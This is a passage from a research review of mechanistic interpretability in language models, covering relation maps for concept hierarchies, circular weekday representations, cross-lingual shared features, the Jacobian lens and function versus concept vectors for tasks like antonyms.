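Many names span several tokens, which Park and colleagues' method cannot handle. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended relation maps to such names. For the text "Tokyo is part of", their map goes from the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" to the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" in a later layer. Running the map backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the activations of places. They predict a place's parent by choosing the direction that has the largest product with the place's activation.

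They fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They made similar splits for people, organisations, organisms and research topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps found the right parent 75% of the time. A standard linear classifier was right 55% of the time, even though its training set included some of the test data. When they shuffled the parent labels, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models.

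They also edited the activations, for example by subtracting "part of France" from "Paris" and adding "part of Germany". The new parent became more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. This criterion is generous, and the new parent became the top choice among the candidates only 31% of the time.

A parent can also be easy to read from an activation but hard to change. In Qwen3 14B, the maps found the right parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of the edits worked. For research topics, the maps were right 53 to 69% of the time across all four models, but only 12 to 19% of the edits worked.

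Sakata and colleagues then asked how general the maps are, by fitting fewer of them to Llama 3.1 8B:

| Maps fitted | Right parent found | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 66% | 36% |
| One per level of the hierarchy (3) | 69% | 38% |
| One per domain (5) | 72% | 51% |
| One per domain and level (12) | 75% | 56% |

A map from one domain also worked fairly well for finding parents in another, but edits made with it were much less successful there, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. If the model relied on a single abstract representation of "belongs to", the edits should have transferred too. Part of the representation does seem to be shared, since one map for all the domains still did far better than random directions, but most of what the model uses appears to be specific to places, people or organisms.

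Another test measured whether an edit to one level carries over to the levels above. Editing Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also made the model favour Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. Across all such edits to locations in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. Because the continent changed about twice as often as the country, the effect can't have spread upwards from the country in many cases. The edit to Tiberias, for example, may have made it more African in general.

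Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that the models already answered correctly. The models had therefore already learned the facts about Asia and Africa, even though those continents were held out when the map was fitted. The same is true of the held-out words in WordNet and the held-out subjects in GPT-J.

### Computing with a circle

The circle of weekdays is a clearer case of a model using the geometry of its representations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group, and the months did the same in another.

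Researchers gave models all 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", with offsets of one to seven days, and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, about what guessing would achieve, so its circular representation doesn't help it with this task.

They tested whether the other two models compute with the circle by replacing one day's coordinates on it with another's and setting the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. With Monday at (1, 0), Thursday is three sevenths of the way around, at (−0.90, 0.43). If the model computes with the circle, giving Monday Thursday's coordinates should change the answer to "Two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Saturday. In the early layers, these edits affected the answers almost as much as replacing the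 whole activation.

Mistral also gave sensible answers for positions that ordinary weekdays don't occupy. When Engels and colleagues tried points at many angles and distances from the center, its answer depended mainly on the angle. Positions between the days on the circle are also meaningful, since "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does.

However, both models did no better than chance when the problem was written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which is the same arithmetic with bare numbers. Their method for weekdays evidently did not extend to this notation. This fails the standard of invariance, even though the circle passes the test of use.

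The circle may also come from word co-occurrence alone. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work in which continuous properties, such as the season a month belongs to, produce circles in word vectors this way. That would explain why GPT-2 has a circle it can't calculate with. Even if Mistral's circle has the same origin, it is still useful, because Mistral must represent days somehow and has learned to calculate with this representation.

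### How often the training data repeats a fact

Co-occurrence also helps explain why some relations are linear and others aren't. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 of Hernandez and colleagues' factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They fitted relation maps to OLMo at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At each stage they counted how often each subject had appeared in the same training sequence as its object, such as "France" with "Paris". For GPT-J they had counts only for the training data as a whole.

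Edits based on a relation's map worked better the more often its subjects and objects had appeared together in the training data. The correlation between this frequency and edit success was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. On average, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. This held even early in training, so the number of repetitions matters more than how long the model has trained.

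A statistical model trained on OLMo used the quality of GPT-J's maps to estimate how often an answer appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities GPT-J gave to correct answers. Some errors were much larger, such as an estimate of 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which appears 2,817 times.

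The main reason for caution about treating linear structure as a sign of abstraction is that the cleanest linear maps belong to facts that appear thousands of times in the training data, which are far from novel. A model can also recall facts without representing them linearly. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but edits based on the linear map worked only 44% of the time. Those stars and constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

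Still, nobody varied the frequencies in a controlled way, so part of the correlation may come from other differences between relations. The counts are averages over a whole relation, so they don't show whether a linear map learned from common pairs works for rare ones, which is the case that matters most for generalization. Frequency also doesn't explain why repetition should produce a linear map when a model could memorize each pair separately.

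### Why directions line up

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study a simpler version of that problem, in which a network learns about objects with two properties, shape and color. The direction from circle to square among red objects may differ from the direction among blue ones. They call the cosine similarity between these two directions "abstraction", and it equals 1 when the directions are identical.

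The result depends on a ratio, ν, that compares two kinds of variation in the data. One is variation that depends on the particular combination of shape and color, and the other is variation that depends on shape alone. For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, alignment at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x is the ratio for the inputs and ν_y is the ratio for the targets the network learns to produce. If ν_x is 1, the shape directions in the raw inputs are not aligned at all. If ν_y is 1/9, the alignment in the targets is 0.8. The network then ends up at 0.5. With nine hidden layers it would reach 0.76, because a deeper network depends more on its targets. Small starting weights can also bring it close to perfect alignment for a long stretch of training, even if it would eventually settle lower.

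Alignment determines how well a probe transfers. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate error rate for a probe that learns shape from red objects and is then tested on blue ones. If the shapes are far enough apart that the error is 2.3% at perfect alignment, it rises to about 16% at an alignment of 0.5 and to 50% at zero.

The theory also predicts that a network's nonlinear steps weaken alignment. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B by removing the nonlinear step from one MLP block. Alignment improved for all 18 concepts they tried, but probes transferred only about one percentage point better on average. These results support the theory, but its exact formulas rest on assumptions that a real language model doesn't meet.

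In this theory, the network trained on all four combinations of shape and color, and only the probe was trained without the blue objects. High alignment therefore shows that the network treats shape the same way in both colors, which is a form of abstraction, but not that it would recognize a square in a color it had never seen.

These results are also hard to combine into one verdict on the linear representation hypothesis. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of different claims. A concept might be a step from one activation to another, a probe that reads activations, one term in a sum of features, or a subspace such as the plane of the weekday circle. These four forms respond differently to a change of coordinates. If the first coordinate doubles, a step of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights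 (1, 1) must become (½, 1) to give the same readings. The step and the probe no longer point the same way, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. So Merullo and colleagues' thresholds, which concern maps for relations, provide little evidence about the category vectors of Park and colleagues.

### Familiar facts and unfamiliar inputs

There is good evidence that models store some knowledge in an orderly way. Category vectors work on words that researchers didn't use to find them, relation maps work on subjects outside the fitting examples, and edits along these directions change answers far more than random edits do. We wouldn't expect this from a lookup table with a separate entry for each fact. Co-occurrence counts may well explain the origin of much of this order, but the origin doesn't tell us what a model can do with it.

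These experiments leave open whether a model can apply the order to something that first appears in the prompt. A prompt could describe an invented animal that has fur and feeds its young milk, without using the word "mammal". Researchers could then check whether the model's activation for the animal contains the mammal offset, and whether removing that offset changes the model's answers about the animal. A new relation would be a harder test, because the model would have no map for it from training. The model would have to infer the relation from examples, or build the whole arrangement of concepts while reading the prompt.

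## One concept shared across languages and tasks

A familiar question can look quite different on the surface, for example when someone asks it in another language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this by having Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They then traced how it reached each answer.

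### The opposite of "small"

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, 30 million of them. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features affect one another and the answer. They then discarded the weak connections and grouped features with related meanings to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so they checked it by changing features in Claude itself.

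The three graphs have much the same structure:

1. On the word for "small", early layers activate features for small size.
2. At the end of the prompt, middle layers activate features for antonyms.
3. Together, these lead to features that favor words for "large".
4. Other features detect the language, for example from an opening quotation mark in a French text, and select the right word in that language.

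The features for size, antonyms and largeness respond in many languages, while each language detector responds to only one. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after weak connections were removed, so the model relies on a somewhat different set of features for each prompt. English also acts as a default, in that the features for "large" promote English words more directly, while other languages depend more on features for a particular word in a particular language.

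Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time. To change the operation, they took synonym features from an English prompt, activated them in all three languages and suppressed the antonym features. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. To change the operand, they replaced the size features with heat features from the English word "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the early language detectors changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that changing a small set of language features in the final layers switched the output language.

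These swaps are good evidence that the model uses shared features, because features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had an effect only from about four times their normal strength, and the researchers used six times. The graphs also omit a step, because the antonym features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the method can't trace. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

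### How much the languages share

They also ran a broader test on paragraphs about many topics, which Claude translated into French and Chinese. For each pair of translations, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. If an English paragraph activated 100 features, its French version activated 80, and 60 were shared, the overlap would be 60/120, or 0.5. They used pairs of unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

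Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. Anthropic reports that it was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, with especially large increases for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. Names and numerals that stay the same in translation could inflate the overlap between English and French, and comparing with unrelated paragraphs doesn't correct for that. This is less of a problem for the Chinese pairs because Chinese text uses Chinese characters for most foreign names. Still, a comparison of two models is weak evidence that overlap increases with model size.

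An independent study, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), found similar sharing in grammar. It compared Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya 23 8B, which was trained for 23 languages. The researchers trained a separate probe for each language and each grammatical concept, such as past tense or plural number, then identified the 32 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, with similar overlap in both models. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

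Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the accuracy of Llama 3's probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 67%. But the features were selected for their influence on the probes, so some drop was expected, and the drop doesn't show that Llama itself uses the features.

They addressed this with a translation experiment, forcing a single feature to a multiple of its usual maximum while the model translated between English, French and German. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely changed the other grammatical properties they checked. In one example, a Turkish sentence about television news that "is showing" white smoke became an English sentence about news that "showed" it. The feminine feature was less precise. When the model translated into German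 an English sentence about a man meeting Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, the feature changed "he" to "she" but also gave Lee a feminine title.

Some interventions failed or produced nonsense, and some concepts needed more than one feature. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features strongly affected a probe but had little effect on what the model wrote.

### A lens for what a model might say

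The "small" experiment follows one concept through one task in several languages. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines whether one representation can serve several tasks, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It starts from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when many brain processes can use it at once, and looks for a similar arrangement in language models. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

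Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which lists how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in an activation *h* at some layer, and the outputs are the final vectors at the same position and at every later one. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these slopes for 1,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged them into a single table *J* for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens score for a token is

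*g* · (*Jh*)

where *g* is the token's unembedding vector. The lens therefore estimates how much the activation would raise the score of that token, now or later, in a typical context.

The averaging is important because it captures a general tendency towards a word rather than the effect in one prompt. Suppose that increasing one number in an activation by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 4 in a text about webs, by 1 in a text about gardens and by 1 in a recipe. The lens records the average, which is 2. Hernandez and colleagues also built their relation maps from slopes, but averaged them over examples of a single relation.

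Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction at each layer. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can produce. The J-space has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the readings are mostly noise, and in later layers they mainly predict the next token.

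For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept to answer, the researchers swapped only the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions. If these were the first two axes, (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7). The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

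Similar swaps produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5, 70% in the larger Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "spider" took effect at a depth about 17% earlier than swapping the answer "8" itself. If the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

They also repeated the question about "small" in Chinese. The lens showed "big" and "bigger" in English in the middle layers, and swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long). The model may translate into English first, but a language-neutral concept that favors English output, like the features for "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, would look the same through the lens.

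### One swap, several tasks

In the most direct test of sharing across tasks, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, replacing "France" with "China", in prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

They extended this to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 trials when they doubled the strength of the swap. Success varied widely between categories. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never worked. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

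A second experiment shows that the effect of a swap depends on the task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it processed a question about the passage:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
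| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language almost always followed the swap, but the swap had little effect on how it continued the passage or detected the interruption. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks. The model therefore uses the same representation for some tasks but not others, and researchers can't tell which from its appearance in the lens.

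### What lies outside the workspace

The lens is built from effects on output, so it isn't surprising that its directions change the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also found directions for the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 two-step questions, swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of its effect seems to pass through the J-space in later layers.

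By two measures, most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations, and at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features belong to it. Many of the features outside it track syntax and layout, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. Neither figure measures the J-space's share of the model's processing, though, because a direction can vary little and still have a large effect.

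To test what the J-space does, Anthropic's researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on translation, analogies, summaries and two-step questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. The researchers suggest that the J-space matters when a model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt calls for, though they can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

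The lens is also limited to directions for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as photosynthesis, shows up only as a fragment. Some swaps may have failed because of this limit rather than because the model lacks a shared concept.

### Does sharing come from translated text?

A model might share features between languages simply because its training data contains translations. Bilingual dictionaries and subtitles put "small" and "petit" close together, and a model could learn from this to treat them alike.

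Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested whether translated sentence pairs help models learn representations shared across languages. They trained four models on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with sentences paired with their translations making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. All four models developed shared representations in their middle layers to a similar degree. Close to 60% of the neurons in layers 14 and 15 of each model barely distinguished the two languages. Translated pairs slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons and may have sped up sharing early in training.

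The model with no pairs still trained on sentences from the same translated collections, but not side by side with their translations. Its web text may also have included some bilingual pages. One of the measures was also unreliable, because even an untrained model gave translated sentences more similar activations than random pairs. Another measure, which tests for correlated patterns after allowing for a linear change of coordinates, didn't have this problem and showed the same level of sharing in all four trained models.

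A stricter test uses models that have each learned only one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such models from the Goldfish family. The non-English models' training text was at most 0.1% English. The researchers gave the models translations of the same sentences and scored how similarly the models arranged them, with 1 meaning identical arrangements. The average score was 0.78 for matching translations and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Scores rose with more training data and were higher for related languages (0.82 for English and German, 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic).

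Zhou and colleagues then looked for a single rotation to line up the English model's activations with the German model's. A rotation keeps all distances and angles the same, so it can't create a shared arrangement that isn't already there. They fitted it on translated sentences, used it to convert an English activation about a country, and patched the result into the German model as it completed a sentence about a different country's capital. In most cases, this raised the probability the German model gave to the English model's answer, though not necessarily enough to change the German model's own answer.

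*The Same but Different* also reports a circuit shared between English and Chinese, in a study that included monolingual models. Together, these results make it unlikely that translated text is the main cause of sharing. The cause may be that people write about much the same things in every language, so "small" and "petit" appear near words with similar meanings, even in separate texts. That would extend Nava and Wyart's explanation of hierarchies, which is based on word co-occurrence.

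This answers the objection about translations, but the content was still familiar to the German model, which had its own training text about France and Paris. Sharing also has limits where knowledge is uneven across languages. Sun, Huang and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a multi-step question in English but fail the same question in another language.

### Familiar concepts in new combinations

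None of these experiments used a concept that was absent from training. Opposites, plurals, countries and months are all common in ordinary text. The swaps do put models into unusual internal states, such as processing Spanish text with "French" in the J-space, but the resulting answers, such as Victor Hugo, rely on familiar facts.

A computation may also work better with familiar kinds of concept. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". When they inserted features for places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to strengthen those features to change the answer.

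New combinations of familiar concepts are more plausible. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature fires in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year became 1998. The feature is therefore not tied to the written format of a sum. But the citation came from a public dataset, so the model may have seen it in training.

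A better candidate comes from the workspace paper, which gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of similar length and one of three tasks. When the model only had to continue the passage, it broke the line in roughly the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers did appear in the lens. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", for forty-six. After the researchers swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, the line break stayed where it was, but the length became "65" and the letter became "S".

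Few texts can contain questions about the first letter of a line's length when spelled out. The researchers had fixed the lens directions before this test, using ordinary text, and the same swap changed the answers to both questions. This comes close to showing that the model can use a concept in a new combination of tasks, although the test covered only eleven passages and nobody searched the training data for similar questions. Counting and spelling are also familiar tasks, and the prompt included plain instructions for combining them, so the model didn't have to work out the task from examples.

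## Vectors for "antonym" and the test of changed format

A model can infer from a few examples that it should give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a single vector, which they call a function vector, can encode much of what the model inferred. When they added this vector to the activations of a model that had been given no examples, the model often performed the task.

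### Building a function vector

In a simple first test, they averaged GPT-J's activation at the last token over many antonym prompts. They then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a prompt containing only a new word. The model gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

Such an average also reflects the prompts' layout, so Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the task:

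1. They averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. They made other prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer followed any rule.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. If it rose from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scored 0.15 on that prompt.
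4. They averaged the scores over many tasks and kept the ten best of GPT-J's 448 heads.

The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task. The heads are the same for every task.

Adding function vectors at layer 9 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompts contained no examples. Accuracy on antonyms reached 48.2%. These figures cover only questions that GPT-J could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym of x 68% of the time, which it almost never does otherwise. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the same method to relations in images.

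The antonym vector can't work like the step from "France" to "Paris". Suppose that adding a vector *v* to "hot" gave "cold". Adding *v* to "cold" would then have to give "hot", so

hot + 2*v* = hot

which is possible only if *v* is zero. The function vector must instead set off a computation in later layers. Consistent with this, function vectors have almost no effect when added near the end of the network, where little computation remains.

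The antonym vector also does more than raise the scores of a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted it directly into token scores, the top words included "lesser", "negate" and "destroy". They then built a second vector that matched the original's scores for the top 100 tokens, but it produced antonyms only 4.8% of the time.

Some function vectors can be combined. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item, added the one for giving the first item's capital, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples of the combined task. The same method worked only 7% of the time for giving the antonym of the last word, compared with 25% from examples.

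Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how Gemma 2 2B combines information from separate examples to identify the task. Its lower layers connect each example's input with its output and pass information from earlier examples to later ones. Its higher layers collect the results at the end of the prompt, largely through function vector heads. Replacing the collected information with information from other examples of the same task didn't hurt performance, but using information from random word pairs largely destroyed it. The connections that collect this information therefore carry the task itself, unlike an induction circuit, which copies particular tokens.

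### Changing the format

A vector that stands for "antonym" shouldn't depend on how a prompt presents its examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, use this as their definition of abstraction. If *f*(*x*) is the network's representation of an input *x*, and *t* is any change that preserves the concept, such as translating the prompt, then

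*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with antonyms, categories (such as table → furniture) and translation. The prompts included open-ended questions in different languages and multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer with a letter.

Function vectors failed the test of changed format. The vectors for open-ended questions grouped by concept, even across languages, but those for multiple-choice questions grouped together regardless of concept. As a result, the vector for multiple-choice antonyms was closer to the one for multiple-choice categories than to the one for open-ended antonyms.

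In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extended the test to seven concepts and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. A concept's function vector from open-ended questions was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice questions. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the difference between word and letter answers doesn't explain the result.

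But nearly perpendicular vectors can still share a component. For example, if the first coordinate stands for "antonym" and the other two for the format, the vectors (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine similarity of 1/26, or about 0.04, even though their antonym components are identical. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared linear representation should show up in the cosine similarity, but a small shared component might not. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing the vectors would be a stricter test.

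Antonym vectors transfer better across smaller changes in format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted antonym vectors from eight wordings, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors gave 74% accuracy both on the wording they came from and on the other seven. Across 12 tasks and six models, after accounting for the choice of task, the cosine similarity between two wordings' vectors explained at most about 1% of the variation in transfer. Vectors that point in different directions can therefore have much the same effect. But all of Nadaf's wordings name the task, which gives the model a strong hint, and none is multiple-choice.

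### Heads that track the concept

Todd and colleagues' method selects heads for their effect on the answer. Opiełka and colleagues instead used representational similarity analysis to find heads whose outputs stay similar when the question format changes. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then correlated those similarities with a table containing 1 for pairs with the same concept and 0 for all other pairs. A head scores well if its outputs are similar for open-ended and multiple-choice antonym questions, but different for antonym and category questions in the same format. They summed the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector.

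Within a concept, these vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Some such grouping was expected because the researchers had chosen the heads for it. The small overlap between these heads and the function vector heads is more surprising. In the 2026 study, the top 20 heads of each type had at most four in common in any of the four models, although both types lie in similar layers.

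Concept vectors also change as the prompt includes more examples. With one example, they grouped mainly by surface features, and with two they began to group by concept. Both the grouping and the model's accuracy improved up to about five examples. This suggests that the model forms the representation from the examples, as in-context inference requires.

A correct concept vector doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The model answered 132 of 300 open-ended questions incorrectly, but the concept vectors for these questions could still match the right concept. The model may have represented the task correctly but failed to produce an antonym. Some answers marked wrong may also have been valid, because the scoring accepted only one answer and many words have several opposites.

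### Steering with both vectors

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues mixed antonyms and French translations among the examples in one prompt. In the 2026 study, Llama 3.1 70B then had to continue from "salty". It gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers added antonym vectors from separate prompts in three formats, which changed the probabilities by these percentage points:

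| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vectors' outputs reflected the format of their original examples. "Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and an opening bracket comes before the letter in a multiple-choice answer. The concept vectors gave "sweet" each time. When the mixed prompt was in Spanish, concept vectors from English examples favored the Spanish antonym. It seems that these vectors strengthen the instruction to give an opposite and the prompt determines the language.

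In the 2025 study, by contrast, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had hardly any effect. In the later study, Opiełka and colleagues chose the steering strength and number of heads that worked best on antonyms across all three formats, which may explain some of the improvement.

Concept vectors are also much weaker when the prompt contains no examples. In the 2025 study, function vectors reached 58% accuracy in the 70B model and concept vectors only 2%. In the 8B model, the figures were 50% and 14%. A concept vector can apparently strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but can rarely get the model to perform a task that the prompt doesn't suggest.

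### "Previous" and "next"

The search for invariant heads failed for two other relations, "previous" and "next". Some prompts used familiar lists, as in Monday → Tuesday. Others showed a row of letters or words mixed with dots, and the answer was the nearest letter or word before or after an asterisk. In ". a c . * b . d", for example, the previous letter is "c".

No head scored above 0.16 for grouping these prompts by concept, while the best score for the verbal concepts was 0.75. The heads' outputs grouped by list type or layout instead. Yet the 70B model answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the asterisk questions correctly, so it can often solve both without a shared representation that this method detects. Opiełka and colleagues link the missing representation to the model's poor results on letter sequences in shuffled alphabets.

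They acknowledge that their method could miss a nonlinear representation. The method may also require too fine a distinction between concepts. A head that represents "neighboring item" in either direction would score badly because its outputs for "previous" and "next" would be alike.

A forum post, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, describes vectors of roughly this kind in Llama 3.2 3B. The experimenters built function vectors for shifting a month forward by a fixed number of months. In the most extreme case, the examples came from only four months. The model could do the task when given these examples. Without examples, adding the vectors raised its accuracy from 8% to 26%, but 95% of its answers were the month before or after the one in the question, whatever the intended shift. Accuracy rose because a neighboring month is sometimes the right answer, as with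 a shift of one. A vector that improves average accuracy may therefore trigger a different function from the one it is named for.

### From invariance to use

For antonyms, the heads with the most invariant outputs are not those that most affect the answer. Opiełka and colleagues tested whether this was because they had patched activations only within one format. They patched head outputs from one format into prompts in another and ranked the heads again. The top five always included function vector heads and never concept vector heads. The evidence is weaker for multiple-choice prompts, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.02, compared with 0.41 when they patched French outputs into English open-ended prompts.

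They suggest two explanations. Concept heads may detect the task and pass it to the function vector heads, which carry it out, or the concept heads may belong to a backup circuit that the model rarely needs. Changing the concept heads' outputs and checking whether the function vector heads' outputs also change would help to decide between these explanations.

Experiments that remove heads suggest that the concept heads do matter. Patching tests one head at a time, so it can miss heads that matter only together. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next letter is B. They ranked heads by how well they represented the pattern across formats and removed them in that order. This lowered accuracy by up to 20.7 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. The random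 heads came from different layers than the concept heads, which may explain part of this difference. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 points more than random removal, and reached that level with fewer heads.

The same study found another case in which the model's answers got worse but its representation stayed correct. Removing 130 heads that attend to repeated items lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the concept heads' outputs every time.

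The opposite inference, from effect to representation, is also unsafe. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in a version of Gemma 2 2B with the sparse autoencoder features for the same concepts. The right feature was among the 20 best matches at most 0.4% of the time. This may be partly due to the autoencoders, since sparse autoencoders recovered known features poorly in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

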